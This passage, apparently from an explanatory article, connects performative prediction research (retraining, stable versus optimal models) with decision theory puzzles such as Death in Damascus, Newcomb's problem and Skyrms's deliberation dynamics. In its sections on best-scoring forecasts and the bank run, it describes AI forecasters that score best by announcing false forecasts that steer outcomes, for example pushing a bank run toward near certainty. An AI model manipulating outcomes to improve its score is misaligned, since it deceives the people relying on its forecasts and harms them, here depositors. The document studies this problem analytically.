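| β (smoothness) | The most the gradient of the loss changes per unit change in θ, or per unit change in the data | 2 |
| γ (strong convexity) | The least curvature of the loss as a function of θ | 2 |
| L_z | The most the loss itself changes per unit change in the data | 2 |

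To see why retraining converges, suppose two models a distance d apart are each retrained once. The data the original models produce differ by at most εd, so at any given θ the gradients of the average loss on the two datasets differ by at most βεd. At the second model's replacement, the gradient is zero on the second dataset and therefore at most βεd on the first. A loss with curvature of at least γ has a gradient of at least γ times the distance from its lowest point, so the two replacements are at most (εβ/γ)d apart.

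When εβ/γ is below 1, the Banach fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is exactly one stable model and that retraining converges to it from any starting point. For the coin, εβ/γ is 0.1, and each retraining shrank the gap to exactly a tenth of its previous size, so the bound can't be improved in this case.

Retraining may never settle if the loss has no curvature. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is βyθ, and the outcome y always equals εθ. The only stable model is θ = 0. Because the loss is linear in θ, the best reply is −1 to any positive y and +1 to any negative y. Retraining from any other starting point therefore jumps between −1 and +1 forever, however small ε is.

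If a small change in the forecast can make the data jump, there may be no stable model. In another example, the forecast θ is a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is always 1 if θ is below 1/2 and always 0 otherwise. Whatever the forecast, a different one would fit the resulting outcome better, as with Skyrms's mean demon, where neither act is ratifiable. Repeated retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0. An optimal forecast still exists, at 1/2.

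Theorem 3.5 requires curvature at every data point, which is a strong condition. With several features, the squared loss on one example is flat in some directions, because different parameters can give the same prediction for that example. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) provides the first positive results on finding stable points for such losses, including the squared and logarithmic losses.

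The other restriction is on how strongly a model may influence its data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, replaces it with an assumption about the form of the influence. He assumes that the average outcome is the sum of a stable signal, which does not depend on the model, and b times the model's own prediction. The coin fits this form if one measures predictions from 1/2, with μX as the signal and ε as b. Each round of retraining with the squared loss then gives

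new prediction = signal + b × old prediction,

which settles if b lies between −1 and 1.

Hardt's example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and then promotes the videos with high predictions. Suppose that a video would get 10 minutes without promotion and that every predicted minute adds two more, so b = 2. A prediction of 10 minutes leads to 30 minutes of watching, a prediction of 30 leads to 70, and the predictions keep growing with each retraining. The only stable prediction is −10 minutes, which is impossible because watch time can't be negative.

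Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions stops this. If the platform adds δ times the squared prediction to the loss, each round gives (signal + b × old prediction)/(1 + δ), and retraining settles whenever b is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With δ = 4, the prediction for this video settles at 3.3 minutes. Predictions stay proportional to the signal, so they rank the videos correctly. But people watch this video for 16.7 minutes, five times as long as predicted, so the resulting model is not performatively stable for the original loss. Oesterheld and colleagues reject such penalties for probability forecasts because the penalized score would no longer reward honest reports, even when the forecast has no influence.

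Hardt also shows that a firm can work out b from two rounds of retraining by dividing the second change in its predictions by the first. For the coin, the changes from 0.2 to 0.22 and from 0.22 to 0.222 are 0.02 and 0.002, so b is 0.1, and the signal is 0.22 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2. The firm can then deploy the stable model without further retraining. In the coin's case, it could also calculate the optimal model, μ/(1 − 2ε), without deploying it first. This works only if the linear form is correct and the environment doesn't change. Hardt notes that if the signal or b drifts over time, the ratio of the changes no longer gives b.

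### How far apart the stable and optimal models can be

Theorem 4.3 of Perdomo and colleagues limits the distance between any stable model and any optimal one:

distance between θ_PO and θ_PS ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

A firm that moves away from a stable model fits the current data less well but may steer the data in its favor. If it moves a distance d, its loss on the stable model's data rises by at least γd²/2, because the stable model minimizes that loss, which is γ-strongly convex. The move also shifts the data by at most εd, which can lower the loss by at most L_zεd. For small d, the reduction can outweigh the increase, but once d exceeds 2L_zε/γ, the increase must be larger. The optimal model therefore lies within that distance of the stable model.

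For the coin, the bound is 2 × 2 × 0.1/2 = 0.2, about seven times the actual distance of 0.028. Moving from the stable model to the optimal one worsens the fit by 0.0008 but gains 0.0014 by steering, for the net improvement of 0.0006 in the table. With so little feedback, a firm that retrains instead of looking for the optimum loses almost nothing.

The guarantee weakens quickly as feedback grows. If the outcome has probability a + bp when the forecast is p, the performative risk under the squared loss is a + (b − 2a)p + (1 − 2b)p². Retraining converges to a single stable forecast whenever b is between 0 and 1. But once b exceeds 1/2, the coefficient of p² is negative, so the risk curves downwards and is lowest at a forecast of 0% or 100%. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that the performative risk can curve downwards even when the conditions for convergence hold.

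### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually false

The coin's stable model matches the true probabilities, as the concert website's stable forecast of 60% did. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a probability forecast is stable exactly when it is true once announced. Strictness matters because a rule that gave every forecast the same score would be proper, but it would make every forecast stable, including false ones.

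When a model forecasts from features, the equivalence also requires that it be able to forecast the true probabilities. If the coin's model had to ignore X, and both kinds of coin were equally common, its stable forecast would be 50% for every toss, which would be correct on average but wrong for each kind of coin.

The best-scoring forecast, by contrast, is usually not true once announced. Slightly changing a true forecast that lies between 0% and 100% introduces a small error, which adds very little to the squared loss. But the change also shifts the outcome's probability by a proportional amount, and the forecaster can choose the direction that makes the outcome easier to predict. A true forecast can therefore have the best score only in special cases, such as when the outcome does not respond to small changes in the forecast, or when the forecast is already at the probability that is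 hardest to predict (50% for squared loss).

Oesterheld and colleagues prove two versions of this. First, for a function f drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, with probability 1 no forecast that gives every outcome a nonzero probability is both true and best-scoring. Second, for every strictly proper scoring rule and every forecast p* that gives every outcome a nonzero probability, there is a function f for which p* is the only true forecast but a different forecast scores better, even though f damps the forecast's influence.

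The proof of the second result starts from a world in which every forecast comes true, f(p) = p. Some forecasts still score better than others, because near-certain outcomes are easier to predict. Pulling f very slightly towards p* then leaves p* as the only true forecast. Scores change continuously, so if the pull is small enough, a forecast that scored better than p* still does. For example, let f(p) = 0.06 + 0.9p. The only true forecast is 60%, with an average squared loss of 0.24. A forecast of 100% makes the event 96% likely and has a loss of 0.04. It is 4 percentage points away from the probability it brings about, but 40 points away from the only true forecast.

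In her work on decision theories for choosing beliefs, the philosopher Hilary Greaves had already described agents who gain accuracy by believing something they know to be false. In one of her cases, Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague embezzled money. The colleague is very good at predicting how strongly Charlie believes this, and the more strongly she believes it, the more likely he is to have scrambled a set of files that she then reads. If Charlie doubted his guilt, she could expect to hold one false belief but many true ones about the files. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that cases like this one need beliefs about several propositions, whereas their own result needs only a single forecast of a yes-or-no event.

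A different scoring rule can help when an event has two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues construct exponential rules under which the best-scoring forecast is as close to the truth as one likes, provided there is a known limit on how steeply f rises or falls. These rules are impractical because the penalty for the same error varies enormously with the true probability. A human expert might lose millions of dollars for an error near 2/3 and a few cents for the same error near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule that achieves this accuracy has the same defect. With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule achieves this accuracy.

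To estimate how large the errors are, they ran a simulation with five possible outcomes. Each simulated world was a table of five randomly drawn probability distributions, one for each outcome the forecast might declare certain. A forecast that spread its probability over several outcomes produced a mixture of those distributions, weighted by the forecast's probabilities. They drew 1,000 worlds and searched each one for the best forecast under a quadratic score, which is equivalent to the squared loss. They stopped 52 searches that took longer than two minutes, which left 948.

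The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the distribution it brought about was 0.100, about the same as the error from moving 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. The average distance to the true forecast was 0.152, equivalent to moving about 11 percentage points. A quarter of the errors were below 0.042 and a quarter were above 0.138.

Surprisingly, the error correlated more strongly with the distance of the true forecast from an even spread over the five outcomes (0.41) than with the strength of the forecast's influence (0.31). These results show that errors can be substantial when an expert knows exactly how the forecast affects the outcome and exploits it. They aren't estimates for real forecasters, because the worlds were random and not fitted to data.

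### The bank run

In the coin example, anyone who wants a true forecast has only one to choose from. Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts the probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all true once announced. All three are stable by the equivalence above.

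Whether retraining reaches a particular one of them depends on the slope of f there. With a strictly proper rule, a round of full retraining replaces the forecast p with f(p), the rate of bank runs that the last forecast produced. If the forecast is slightly off a fixed point, the next one is off by the slope times as much:

| True forecast | Slope of f | Forecasts nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | Move towards 10% |
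| 60% | 1.225 | Move away from 60% |
| 90% | 0.64 | Move towards 90% |

From 50%, the forecasts fall to 47.6%, 44.6%, 41.0% and so on, and come within one percentage point of 10% in the eleventh round. From 70%, they rise to 71.8%, 73.8%, 75.9% and on towards 90%. Retraining converges to 10% from any start below 60% and to 90% from any start above it. The forecast stays at 60% only if it starts there. Gradual retraining has the same dividing line because it also moves the forecast towards f(p).

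Theorem 3.5 doesn't apply because f's slope around 60% is above 1, the theorem's limit under the squared loss. But Oesterheld and colleagues note that retraining still converges to a fixed point from nearby starts if the slope at that point is between −1 and 1.

A forecaster who minimized average squared loss wouldn't choose any of the three forecasts. The 10% and 90% forecasts each have an average loss of 0.09, and the 60% forecast has a loss of 0.24. Announcing that a run is certain makes a run 94.6% likely and has the lowest average loss, 0.054.

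### Choosing among true forecasts

In decision theory, the newspaper is like a person with several ratifiable acts, such as someone who faces Skyrms's nice demon. That person could settle on either act after deliberating, just as retraining could leave the newspaper at 90%. The second step of Jeffrey's rule is to maximize expected utility among the ratifiable acts. If utility is just the score, this step eliminates 60% and leaves 10% and 90% tied.

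Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the middle forecast never scores best. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a true forecast is a mixture of other true forecasts, at least one of those others scores better. Which of the two extremes scores best depends on the scoring rule. Under the exponential rules, a true forecast scores better the more probability it gives to whichever outcome comes first in the formula. If that outcome is "the bank suffers a run", the 90% forecast scores higher than the 10% one. Depositors would much prefer 10%, but their interests don't affect the score.

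With retraining, the starting point decides which true forecast the system reaches, regardless of how each would score. Oesterheld and colleagues think this may make an AI forecaster safer, because the system doesn't choose among true forecasts in pursuit of any goal. But in the bank example, an early forecast of 61% instead of 59% could eventually raise the chance of a run from 10% to 90%.

In an example from Greaves, the test for truth rules out no degree of belief. Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If he believes to degree x that he will make it, his chance of making it is x. Every degree of belief is therefore true once he holds it, and retraining would leave him where he started. On her causal theory with deliberation, any degree is permissible. Judged by expected accuracy, 0 and 1 are tied for best, since Bob would be certain and correct either way. Only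 something other than accuracy, such as his wish to survive, gives him a reason to prefer 1.

Fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), a proposal from AI alignment researchers, makes this the rule. An agent that starts with ordinary probabilities might already have the unlucky ones, so in FixDT it starts with a map like f, from the probabilities it might adopt to the probabilities that would then be correct. It must settle on a fixed point of this map, choosing the one with the highest expected utility if there are several. Bob would be certain of success, and a newspaper that wanted to prevent bank runs would forecast 10%. These are Jeffrey's two steps, except that the agent chooses probabilities instead of acts, and the second step uses how good the outcomes are instead of how well the forecast scores. FixDT requires the map to be continuous so that a fixed point exists. This excludes maps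 like the one that jumps at 1/2, which also describes a sentence that is true exactly when one gives it a probability below 1/2.

To follow FixDT, the newspaper has to know where the fixed points are, and it may not be able to learn this from experience. It can learn about attracting fixed points, like 10% and 90%, because a forecast slightly off from one of them produces runs at a rate even closer to it. But a forecast of 61% produces runs 61.2% of the time, which suggests that the forecast was too low, even though the nearby fixed point is 60%. If the best fixed point were like the one at 60%, an agent that learned from its record would drift away from it.

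A newspaper that has settled on one fixed point can fail to discover another, even an attracting one. Suppose the newspaper forecasts 90% and believes that no other forecast would come true. Runs then occur 90% of the time, as it expects, so its record can't correct the mistake. To discover that 10% would also come true, it would have to publish some forecasts below 60%, each of which it would expect to be false.

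## Death in Damascus: retraining compared with deliberation

The newspaper that forecasts a bank run could settle on more than one true forecast, but in Death in Damascus, someone choosing between two cities can't settle on either. According to *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the story in 1978, in the same paper that introduced causal decision theory.

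You are in Damascus and run into Death, who tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. His appointment book names a time and a place, and you will die if you are there then. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death is a reliable predictor, and he has already made the appointment for the city where he expects you to be. If you decide to flee, you have good evidence that the appointment is in Aleppo, so you would do better to stay. If you decide to stay, you would likewise do better to flee.

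Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the story an uneven set of payoffs:

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 5 |

They also let you choose at random. Write a for the probability that you go to Aleppo. Death knows a but not how your random choice will turn out, and he goes to Aleppo with the same probability a. The expected values of the two cities are then

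Aleppo: 5a + 10(1 − a) = 10 − 5a

Damascus: 10a

If the agent has firmly decided on Aleppo (a = 1), going to Aleppo is worth 5 and going to Damascus is worth 10. If the agent has firmly decided on Damascus (a = 0), going to Damascus is worth 0 and going to Aleppo is worth 10. In both cases the other city is worth more, so neither pure choice is ratifiable.

Bell and colleagues apply the test to a mixture by treating the probabilities as the decision and the city you end up in as the act. A mixture is ratifiable if every act it might select has the highest expected utility given that mixture. A mixture that might select either city is therefore ratifiable only if the two cities have equal expected utility, so 10 − 5a = 10a and a = 2/3. Each city then has an expected utility of 6.67, and this is the only ratifiable mixture.

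The ratifiable mixture is also the best one. The average payoff of a mixture is a(10 − 5a) + (1 − a)10a = 20a − 15a², which is highest at a = 2/3. The two coincide because swapping the rows and columns of the payoff table leaves it unchanged. Raising a slightly increases your payoff against Death's present plan at a rate of 10 − 15a, and the resulting change in Death's plan increases it at the same rate, so learning and steering both stop at 2/3. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) gives a version in which survival is worth 10, death is worth 0, and fleeing lowers the payoff by 1 either way. Swapping rows and columns does change this table. If Death predicts perfectly, the ratifiable mixture is 0.45 and the best one is 0.475, although their payoffs differ by only about 0.01.

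The mean demon problem from the first section, where a correctly predicted act brings a loss of 50 or 100 depending on the act, is almost the same as Death in Damascus. If x is the probability of the act with the smaller loss, that act is better by 100 − 150x. In Death in Damascus, Aleppo is better by 10 − 15a. The difference is ten times as large in the mean demon problem, but it changes sign at the same mixture, 2/3.

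### Deliberating in small steps

Finding the mixture by algebra doesn't explain how a person could arrive at it by thinking. In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, Skyrms (1990) built a theory of dynamic deliberation, in which a person's leanings change as they think about what to do. Harper, who helped introduce the Damascus story, summarises and criticises this theory in *Dynamic Deliberation* (1993).

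A deliberator starts in a state of indecision, which is a probability for each act. The value of the status quo is the expected utility of choosing at random with those probabilities:

status quo = Σ_A P(A) U(A).

The deliberator then compares each act with the status quo. If an act is worth more, the excess is its "covetability", Cov(A), and otherwise Cov(A) is zero. The website *Deliberation Dynamics*, which simulates the theory, gives this rule for the new probabilities:

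P′(A) = (k P(A) + Cov(A)) / (k + Σ_B Cov(B)).

The constant k measures the deliberator's caution, so a larger k means smaller steps. Skyrms called this the Nash dynamic because John Nash used a similar construction to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium.

Information feedback, as Harper calls it, follows each step. The deliberator's leaning is evidence about the world, so it changes the probabilities of the states and therefore the expected utilities. In Death in Damascus, someone who leans towards Aleppo with probability a also believes with probability a that Death has gone there.

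Take k = 10 and a = 0.5. Aleppo is worth 7.5, Damascus 5 and the status quo 6.25. Aleppo exceeds the status quo by 1.25 and Damascus doesn't exceed it, so the new probability of Aleppo is

(10 × 0.5 + 1.25) / (10 + 1.25) = 0.556.

At this leaning Death is more likely to be in Aleppo, so Aleppo's value falls to 7.22 and Damascus's rises to 5.56, which narrows Aleppo's advantage. The next two steps raise the probability of choosing Aleppo to 0.586 and then 0.606, and the twelfth brings it within 0.01 of 2/3. At 2/3 both cities are worth the same as the status quo, so the rule leaves the probability unchanged. A state that further deliberation leaves unchanged is called a deliberational equilibrium.

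Other rules would lead to the same equilibrium. Skyrms requires only that a rule "seeks the good". As Harper explains it, the rule may raise the probability of an act only if the act is worth more than the status quo, and it must raise the total probability of all such acts. Harper reports Skyrms's result that, if the feedback is continuous, a rule that seeks the good leads to an equilibrium that is also an equilibrium for every other such rule.

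Skyrms also studied a "Darwin dynamic" from evolutionary game theory, which multiplies each act's probability by the ratio of the act's value to that of the status quo. Starting from 0.5, it gives 0.6, 0.636 and 0.652 here, roughly halving the distance to 2/3 each time. But it can't raise a probability of zero, so someone certain of going to Aleppo would stay certain, even though Damascus is then worth twice as much.

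### Retraining on the same problem

The story becomes a performative prediction problem if the model is the mixture a and the data are Death's whereabouts. The loss is the payoff with its sign reversed. If a is the mixture in use and b the mixture one scores, the decoupled performative risk is

DPR(a, b) = −[b(10 − 5a) + (1 − b)10a] = −10a − b(10 − 15a).

Full retraining picks the b with the lowest loss on the data from a. The loss is linear in b, so the minimum is at one end: b = 1 if a is below 2/3, and b = 0 if a is above it. Starting from a = 0.5, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Every switch looks worth making because the other city has a payoff of 10 on the latest data. But Death predicts every switch, so the actual payoffs alternate between 5 and 0 and average 2.5, compared with 6.67 for the stable mixture.

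Gradual retraining takes a small step in the same direction. The loss falls at a rate of 10 − 15a as b increases, so with a step size η the update is

new a = a + η(10 − 15a).

Each round multiplies the mixture's distance from 2/3 by 1 − 15η. Retraining converges if that factor lies between −1 and 1, so η must be below 2/15, or about 0.133. At η = 2/15 the mixture keeps alternating between two values on either side of 2/3. With a larger η it overshoots further each time until it reaches the edge of the range. At η = 0.15 it ends up alternating between 1 and 0.25.

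The table shows the probability of Aleppo under both kinds of retraining and under the Nash dynamic with a cautious and an incautious deliberator:

| Round | Full retraining | Gradual retraining, η = 0.02 | Deliberation, k = 10 | Deliberation, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.550 | 0.556 | 0.778 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.585 | 0.586 | 0.339 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.845 |
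| 4 | 0 | 0.627 | 0.620 | 0.260 |

The cautious deliberator and the gradual retrainer follow almost the same path because each step of the Nash dynamic is a gradual retraining step whose size depends on the current leaning. If C is the covetability of the better city, the step size is η = (1 − a)²/(k + C) when a is below 2/3 and η = a²/(k + C) when it is above.

At the other extreme, k = 0, the rule gives all the probability to the better city at once, which is full retraining. Lowering k therefore moves the rule from gradual to full retraining. The incautious deliberator in the last column, with k = 1, ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.24. Near 2/3 the rule converges only if k is above 4/3.

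These oscillations qualify the result that Harper reports. The Nash dynamic seeks the good and the feedback here is continuous, yet with k = 1 deliberation doesn't reach the equilibrium, because large steps can keep jumping over it. Khan notes that Skyrms assumes continuous deliberation, as if each step were infinitely small, and with two acts such a deliberator can't jump over 2/3. In *Chaos and the Explanatory Significance of Equilibrium* (1993), Skyrms argues that anyone who asks how people reach an equilibrium must also ask whether they reach it.

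Full retraining also seeks the good. Starting from a probability of 0.5 for each city, it raises the probability of Aleppo, which is worth more than the status quo, and lowers that of Damascus, which is worth less. It differs from the cautious deliberator only in how much it changes the probabilities.

Gradual retraining can break the first condition when there are more than two acts. Suppose three acts are worth 10, 6 and 0, and their current probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the status quo is worth 8.6. A small gradient step that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1 changes each one in proportion to the act's value minus the plain average of the three values, 5.33. It therefore raises the probability of the act worth 6, which a rule that seeks the good wouldn't do because 6 is less than 8.6. So gradual retraining closely resembles Skyrms's deliberator but isn't the same.

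### Why not jump?

A cautious deliberator needs a reason not to move straight to the act that currently looks best. Skyrms argues that deliberating can produce information relevant to the expected utilities, and that someone who moves straight to an act does so before using that information. In the Damascus case, the information is that Death has probably foreseen whatever you now lean towards.

Harper objects that the rules stay slow even when there is nothing left to learn. In one of his games, the first stage of deliberation settles what the opponent will do, so the player's best act is obvious. The Darwin dynamic still raises that act's probability gradually, from 0.5 to 0.667, 0.8 and 0.889, and reaches only 0.995 after eight stages. Harper thinks the theory needs a rule for taking a shortcut in such cases. Similarly, if a firm's data don't react to its model, full retraining finds the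 best model in one round, while gradual retraining takes many.

Jumping is also harmless when deciding on an act makes it look better. Take the nice demon from the first section, which rewards a correctly predicted act with 1 or 2 units, and let x be the probability of the act with the smaller reward. That act is worth x, and its rival is worth 2(1 − x). Someone who starts at x = 0.5 jumps to the act with the larger reward and stays there. A cautious deliberator gets there too, but more slowly. The mixture x = 2/3 is also ratifiable, but both deliberators move away from it unless they start exactly there. Whether a rule reaches a ratifiable mixture therefore depends on the feedback as well as the step size.

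A deliberator in Damascus can also change his mind before anyone has travelled, so a mistaken step does him no harm, but he has to know how Death responds to his leanings. A firm doesn't need to know in advance how people will respond, because it can deploy a model and collect the data. But it incurs real losses in every round, like the traveller in the table who meets Death each time he switches cities.

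### The linear counterexample

Perdomo and colleagues give an example, with outcome y = εθ and loss βyθ, in which full retraining jumps between −1 and +1 forever. This example has the same structure as Death in Damascus with even payoffs, where meeting Death is worth 0 in either city.

With even payoffs, Aleppo is worth 10(1 − a) and Damascus 10a, so the decoupled risk is

DPR(a, b) = −10a − 10b + 20ab.

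Now measure each mixture on a scale from −1 (certainly Damascus) to +1 (certainly Aleppo), by setting θ = 2a − 1 and φ = 2b − 1. The formula becomes

DPR(θ, φ) = 5θφ − 5.

In Perdomo and colleagues' example, the decoupled performative risk is DPR(θ, φ) = εβθφ. If εβ = 5, this differs from the traveller's expected loss only by the constant −5, which doesn't affect which model is best. The example's only stable point, θ = 0, corresponds to the traveller tossing a fair coin, and the jumps between +1 and −1 during retraining correspond to his changes of mind between Aleppo and Damascus.

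Full retraining can leave the stable point even if it starts there. At θ = 0 every model has the same loss on the resulting data, and Perdomo and colleagues allow the procedure to break such ties arbitrarily, so the next round could select a different model. In practice a firm would also estimate Death's habits from a finite number of days. If its estimate were slightly too high or too low, full retraining would send everyone to a single city.

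Gradual retraining does converge here, since each round multiplies θ by 1 − ηεβ, which brings it closer to 0 if η is below 2/(εβ). Perdomo and colleagues' theorem for gradual retraining doesn't explain this because, like the theorem for full retraining, it relies on the curvature of the loss to pull successive models together. In this example they converge because leaning towards either city changes the data in a way that makes the other more attractive. If ε were negative, leaning towards one end would make that end more attractive, as with the nice demon, and gradual retraining would move away from 0.

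For losses without curvature, Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding a quadratic penalty. In the uneven problem, adding (λ/2)(b − 1/2)² to the loss penalises mixtures far from a fair coin toss. Full retraining then gives b = 1/2 + (10 − 15a)/λ, limited to the range from 0 to 1, and it converges if λ is above 15. But it converges to the wrong mixture, which for λ = 30 is 0.556 instead of 0.667. Penalising the distance from the current mixture a avoids this error. Adding (b − a)²/(2η) and retraining fully gives b = a + η(10 − 15a), which is exactly one step of gradual retraining. This penalty is zero once the mixture stops changing, so it doesn't shift the stable point.

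### When a stable point exists

Retraining can converge only if a stable model exists. Proposition 4.1 of Perdomo and colleagues guarantees one under much weaker conditions than their convergence theorem. The set of possible parameters must be closed, bounded and convex. The loss must be continuous and convex in the parameters, but it need not be strongly convex, and the sensitivity ε can be any finite number. Bell and colleagues prove a similar result for decision problems like Newcomb's. A ratifiable mixture of acts always exists if the payoffs and the environment's response change continuously with the probabilities of the acts.

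Both results extend the argument that a continuous curve drawn from the left edge of a square to the right must touch the diagonal. For Death in Damascus, the horizontal axis shows the mixture in use and the vertical axis shows the best reply to it. The reply is 1 to the left of 2/3 and 0 to the right. If you can choose only pure acts, the graph has a gap at 2/3 and never meets the diagonal. If you can randomize, every mixture is a best reply at 2/3, so a vertical line fills the gap and crosses the diagonal. Bell and colleagues use a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani that covers graphs with such vertical stretches.

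If the loss is convex, the vertical line has no holes, because every model between two that tie for the lowest loss also has that loss and is therefore a best reply. Randomizing achieves this for any set of acts, because the expected payoff of a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs of its acts. So a decision theorist can secure a ratifiable choice by adding mixtures, while a machine learning researcher gets a stable model by assuming a convex loss.

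Neither remedy works if a small change in the model can make the data jump. In Example 3.4 of Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 for any forecast below 1/2 and 0 for any other. The squared loss is well behaved, but the best reply jumps from 1 to 0 when the forecast reaches 1/2, so no forecast is the best reply to itself. The same problem can arise with Death. Suppose he always visits the city where you are more likely to be, and picks Damascus if the chances are equal. If your probability a of going to Aleppo is at most 1/2, he goes to Damascus and you would rather be in Aleppo. If a is above 1/2, he goes to Aleppo and you would rather be in Damascus. No mixture is therefore ratifiable. There is no best mixture either, because your average payoff approaches 7.5 as a falls towards 1/2 but is only 5 at 1/2.

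Bell and colleagues think that many realistic cases are continuous. Even a predictor who could read an AI system's source code might not be able to work out its exact probabilities, and would have to estimate them by running the code several times. The chance of each prediction then varies smoothly with the system's probabilities. Suppose you go to Aleppo with probability a, and Death simulates your choice three times and goes to the city that comes up more often. He will be in Aleppo with probability 3a² − 2a³. This equals 2/3 when a is about 0.613, so there is a ratifiable mixture again.

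Skyrms warns that in his mean demon problem, randomizing provides a ratifiable act only if it carries no penalty and the demon can't predict its outcome. If tossing a coin in Damascus carried any penalty, then after deciding to toss it you would do better to skip the toss and go straight to either city. If Death could foresee how the coin would land, you would get 5 in Aleppo and 0 in Damascus, and randomizing would gain you nothing.

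### What the equilibrium recommends

Philosophers agree more about where the equilibrium is than about what to do there. As Khan describes the debate, Gibbard and Harper thought instability was the right verdict because neither choice is ratifiable, while Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce use deliberation to reach a definite answer, the mixed act. Khan gives this as a 0.474 chance of fleeing if Death is right 99% of the time and fleeing lowers the payoff by 1. Setting the expected utilities of the two cities equal gives about 0.449. Khan's figure is closer to the mixture with the highest average payoff.

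Joyce treats the mixture as something one can do, given a chance device to make the choice. Skyrms and Huttegger, whose agents can perform only pure acts, treat it as a description of a person who is still undecided. Harper offers a way to connect the two readings by taking the equilibrium probabilities as the best estimate of what the undecided person would do if forced to choose. A firm always has some model in use, so it has no counterpart to indecision, and its stable mixture must be one it can deploy.

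On any reading, the equilibrium doesn't determine which city you should choose. At equilibrium, both cities and every mixture of them have the same expected utility, so Khan says all of them are equally permissible for a deliberating causalist. The 2/3 mixture stands out in Bell and colleagues' version only because it is the one choice you wouldn't want to change after learning you had made it.

The Murder Lesion case shows what difference this makes. You are deciding whether to shoot someone named Alfred. You may have a brain lesion that makes people both more likely to shoot and likely to miss. Shooting is worth 10 if you don't have the lesion and −10 if you do, and refraining is worth 0. In the version Joyce uses, you start with a 30% chance of having the lesion, so shooting has an expected utility of 4. The philosopher Andy Egan took such cases to show that causal decision theory requires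 shooting and that only refraining is rational. Joyce rejects both claims.

In his example, the initial value of shooting doesn't settle what you should do. You initially think there is a 28% chance that you will shoot. The chance that you have the lesion is 75% if you shoot and 12.5% if you don't. As you lean towards shooting, you therefore become more confident that you have the lesion, and shooting looks worse. If those two conditional probabilities stay fixed, deliberation stops when the chance of shooting is 60%. The chance of having the lesion is then 50%, and shooting and refraining are both worth 0. Causal decision theory then permits refraining but doesn't require it.

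Skyrms describes another option for someone who can see in advance that no act is ratifiable. Such a person "may as well forget about ratifiability" and choose the act that now has the highest expected utility, accepting the regret that will follow. Rabinowicz recommended this too. Which act that is depends on the person's initial beliefs. In Bell and colleagues' version, someone who thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city goes to Aleppo, while someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that Death is in Aleppo stays in Damascus.

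Starting points also matter when there are several equilibria. In one game that Harper analyses, a player who begins with equal probabilities for three acts settles on a safe act worth 0.6, although Harper argues that two rational players would reach an outcome worth 1 to that player. He concludes that deliberation alone can't correct this and that the theory needs an account of which starting probabilities are reasonable.

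Evidentialists can deliberate too, but they may reach a different decision from causalists. Huttegger proposed a model in which deliberation gradually removes the correlation between the act and the state. Khan applies it to the version in which fleeing lowers the payoff by 1. Suppose a traveller named Tereza initially thinks that Death has a 99% chance of being in whichever city she chooses. She has one probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays and another if she flees. If she moves these towards each other at the same rate, she ends up thinking that Death has a 50% chance of being in Aleppo whatever she does. Staying is then worth 5 and fleeing 4, so she firmly decides to stay. She would end at the causalist's mixture only if the two processes, weakening the correlation and shifting towards the better act, ran at exactly the right relative speeds. In machine learning terms, Tereza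 comes to treat the data as independent of the model, so her final problem is ordinary supervised learning.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz holds that a person with no ratifiable act should remain in a stable state of indecision, one in which no pure option is better than the present state. But he notes that some problems have no such state either, and he isn't sure what to say about them. He also wonders whether the right answer for those problems would justify relaxing the ratifiability requirement in some cases where ratifiable acts exist.

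## Newcomb's problem as a performative prediction problem

In Death in Damascus, the ratifiable mixture is the best one, or very nearly. In Newcomb's problem, the ratifiable and best choices are at opposite ends of the range of mixtures. Taking both boxes is the only performatively stable choice, however accurate the predictor is, but taking one box is performatively optimal as soon as the predictor does slightly better than a coin toss. The derivation below applies Perdomo and colleagues' definitions to Newcomb's problem, which their paper doesn't discuss.

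### The loss, the data and the risk

The model is a single number θ, the probability of taking only the opaque box. A firm one-boxer has θ = 1 and a firm two-boxer has θ = 0. The data are also a single number, z, which is 1 if the million is in the opaque box and 0 if it isn't. The predictor is right with probability q, which is at least 1/2 and is the same for both choices. The million is there if the person takes one box and the predictor foresaw it, or if the person takes both and the predictor got it wrong. Under D(θ) its probability is therefore

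P(z = 1) = qθ + (1 − q)(1 − θ) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)θ.

Let the loss be the payoff with its sign reversed, in thousands of dollars. The opaque box pays 1000z to everyone, and the transparent box adds 1 with probability 1 − θ:

ℓ(z; θ) = −1000z − (1 − θ).

Averaging over the data gives

DPR(θ, θ′) = −1000[(1 − q) + (2q − 1)θ] − (1 − θ′)

PR(θ) = −1000(1 − q) − 1 − [1000(2q − 1) − 1]θ.

The first term of the decoupled risk depends only on the model in use, which determines how often the opaque box contains the million. The second term depends only on the model being scored, which determines how often the player collects the extra thousand. That thousand is worth the same whatever the opaque box holds, so the best reply to any θ is θ′ = 0. Two-boxing is therefore the only stable model for every q, even when the predictor never errs.

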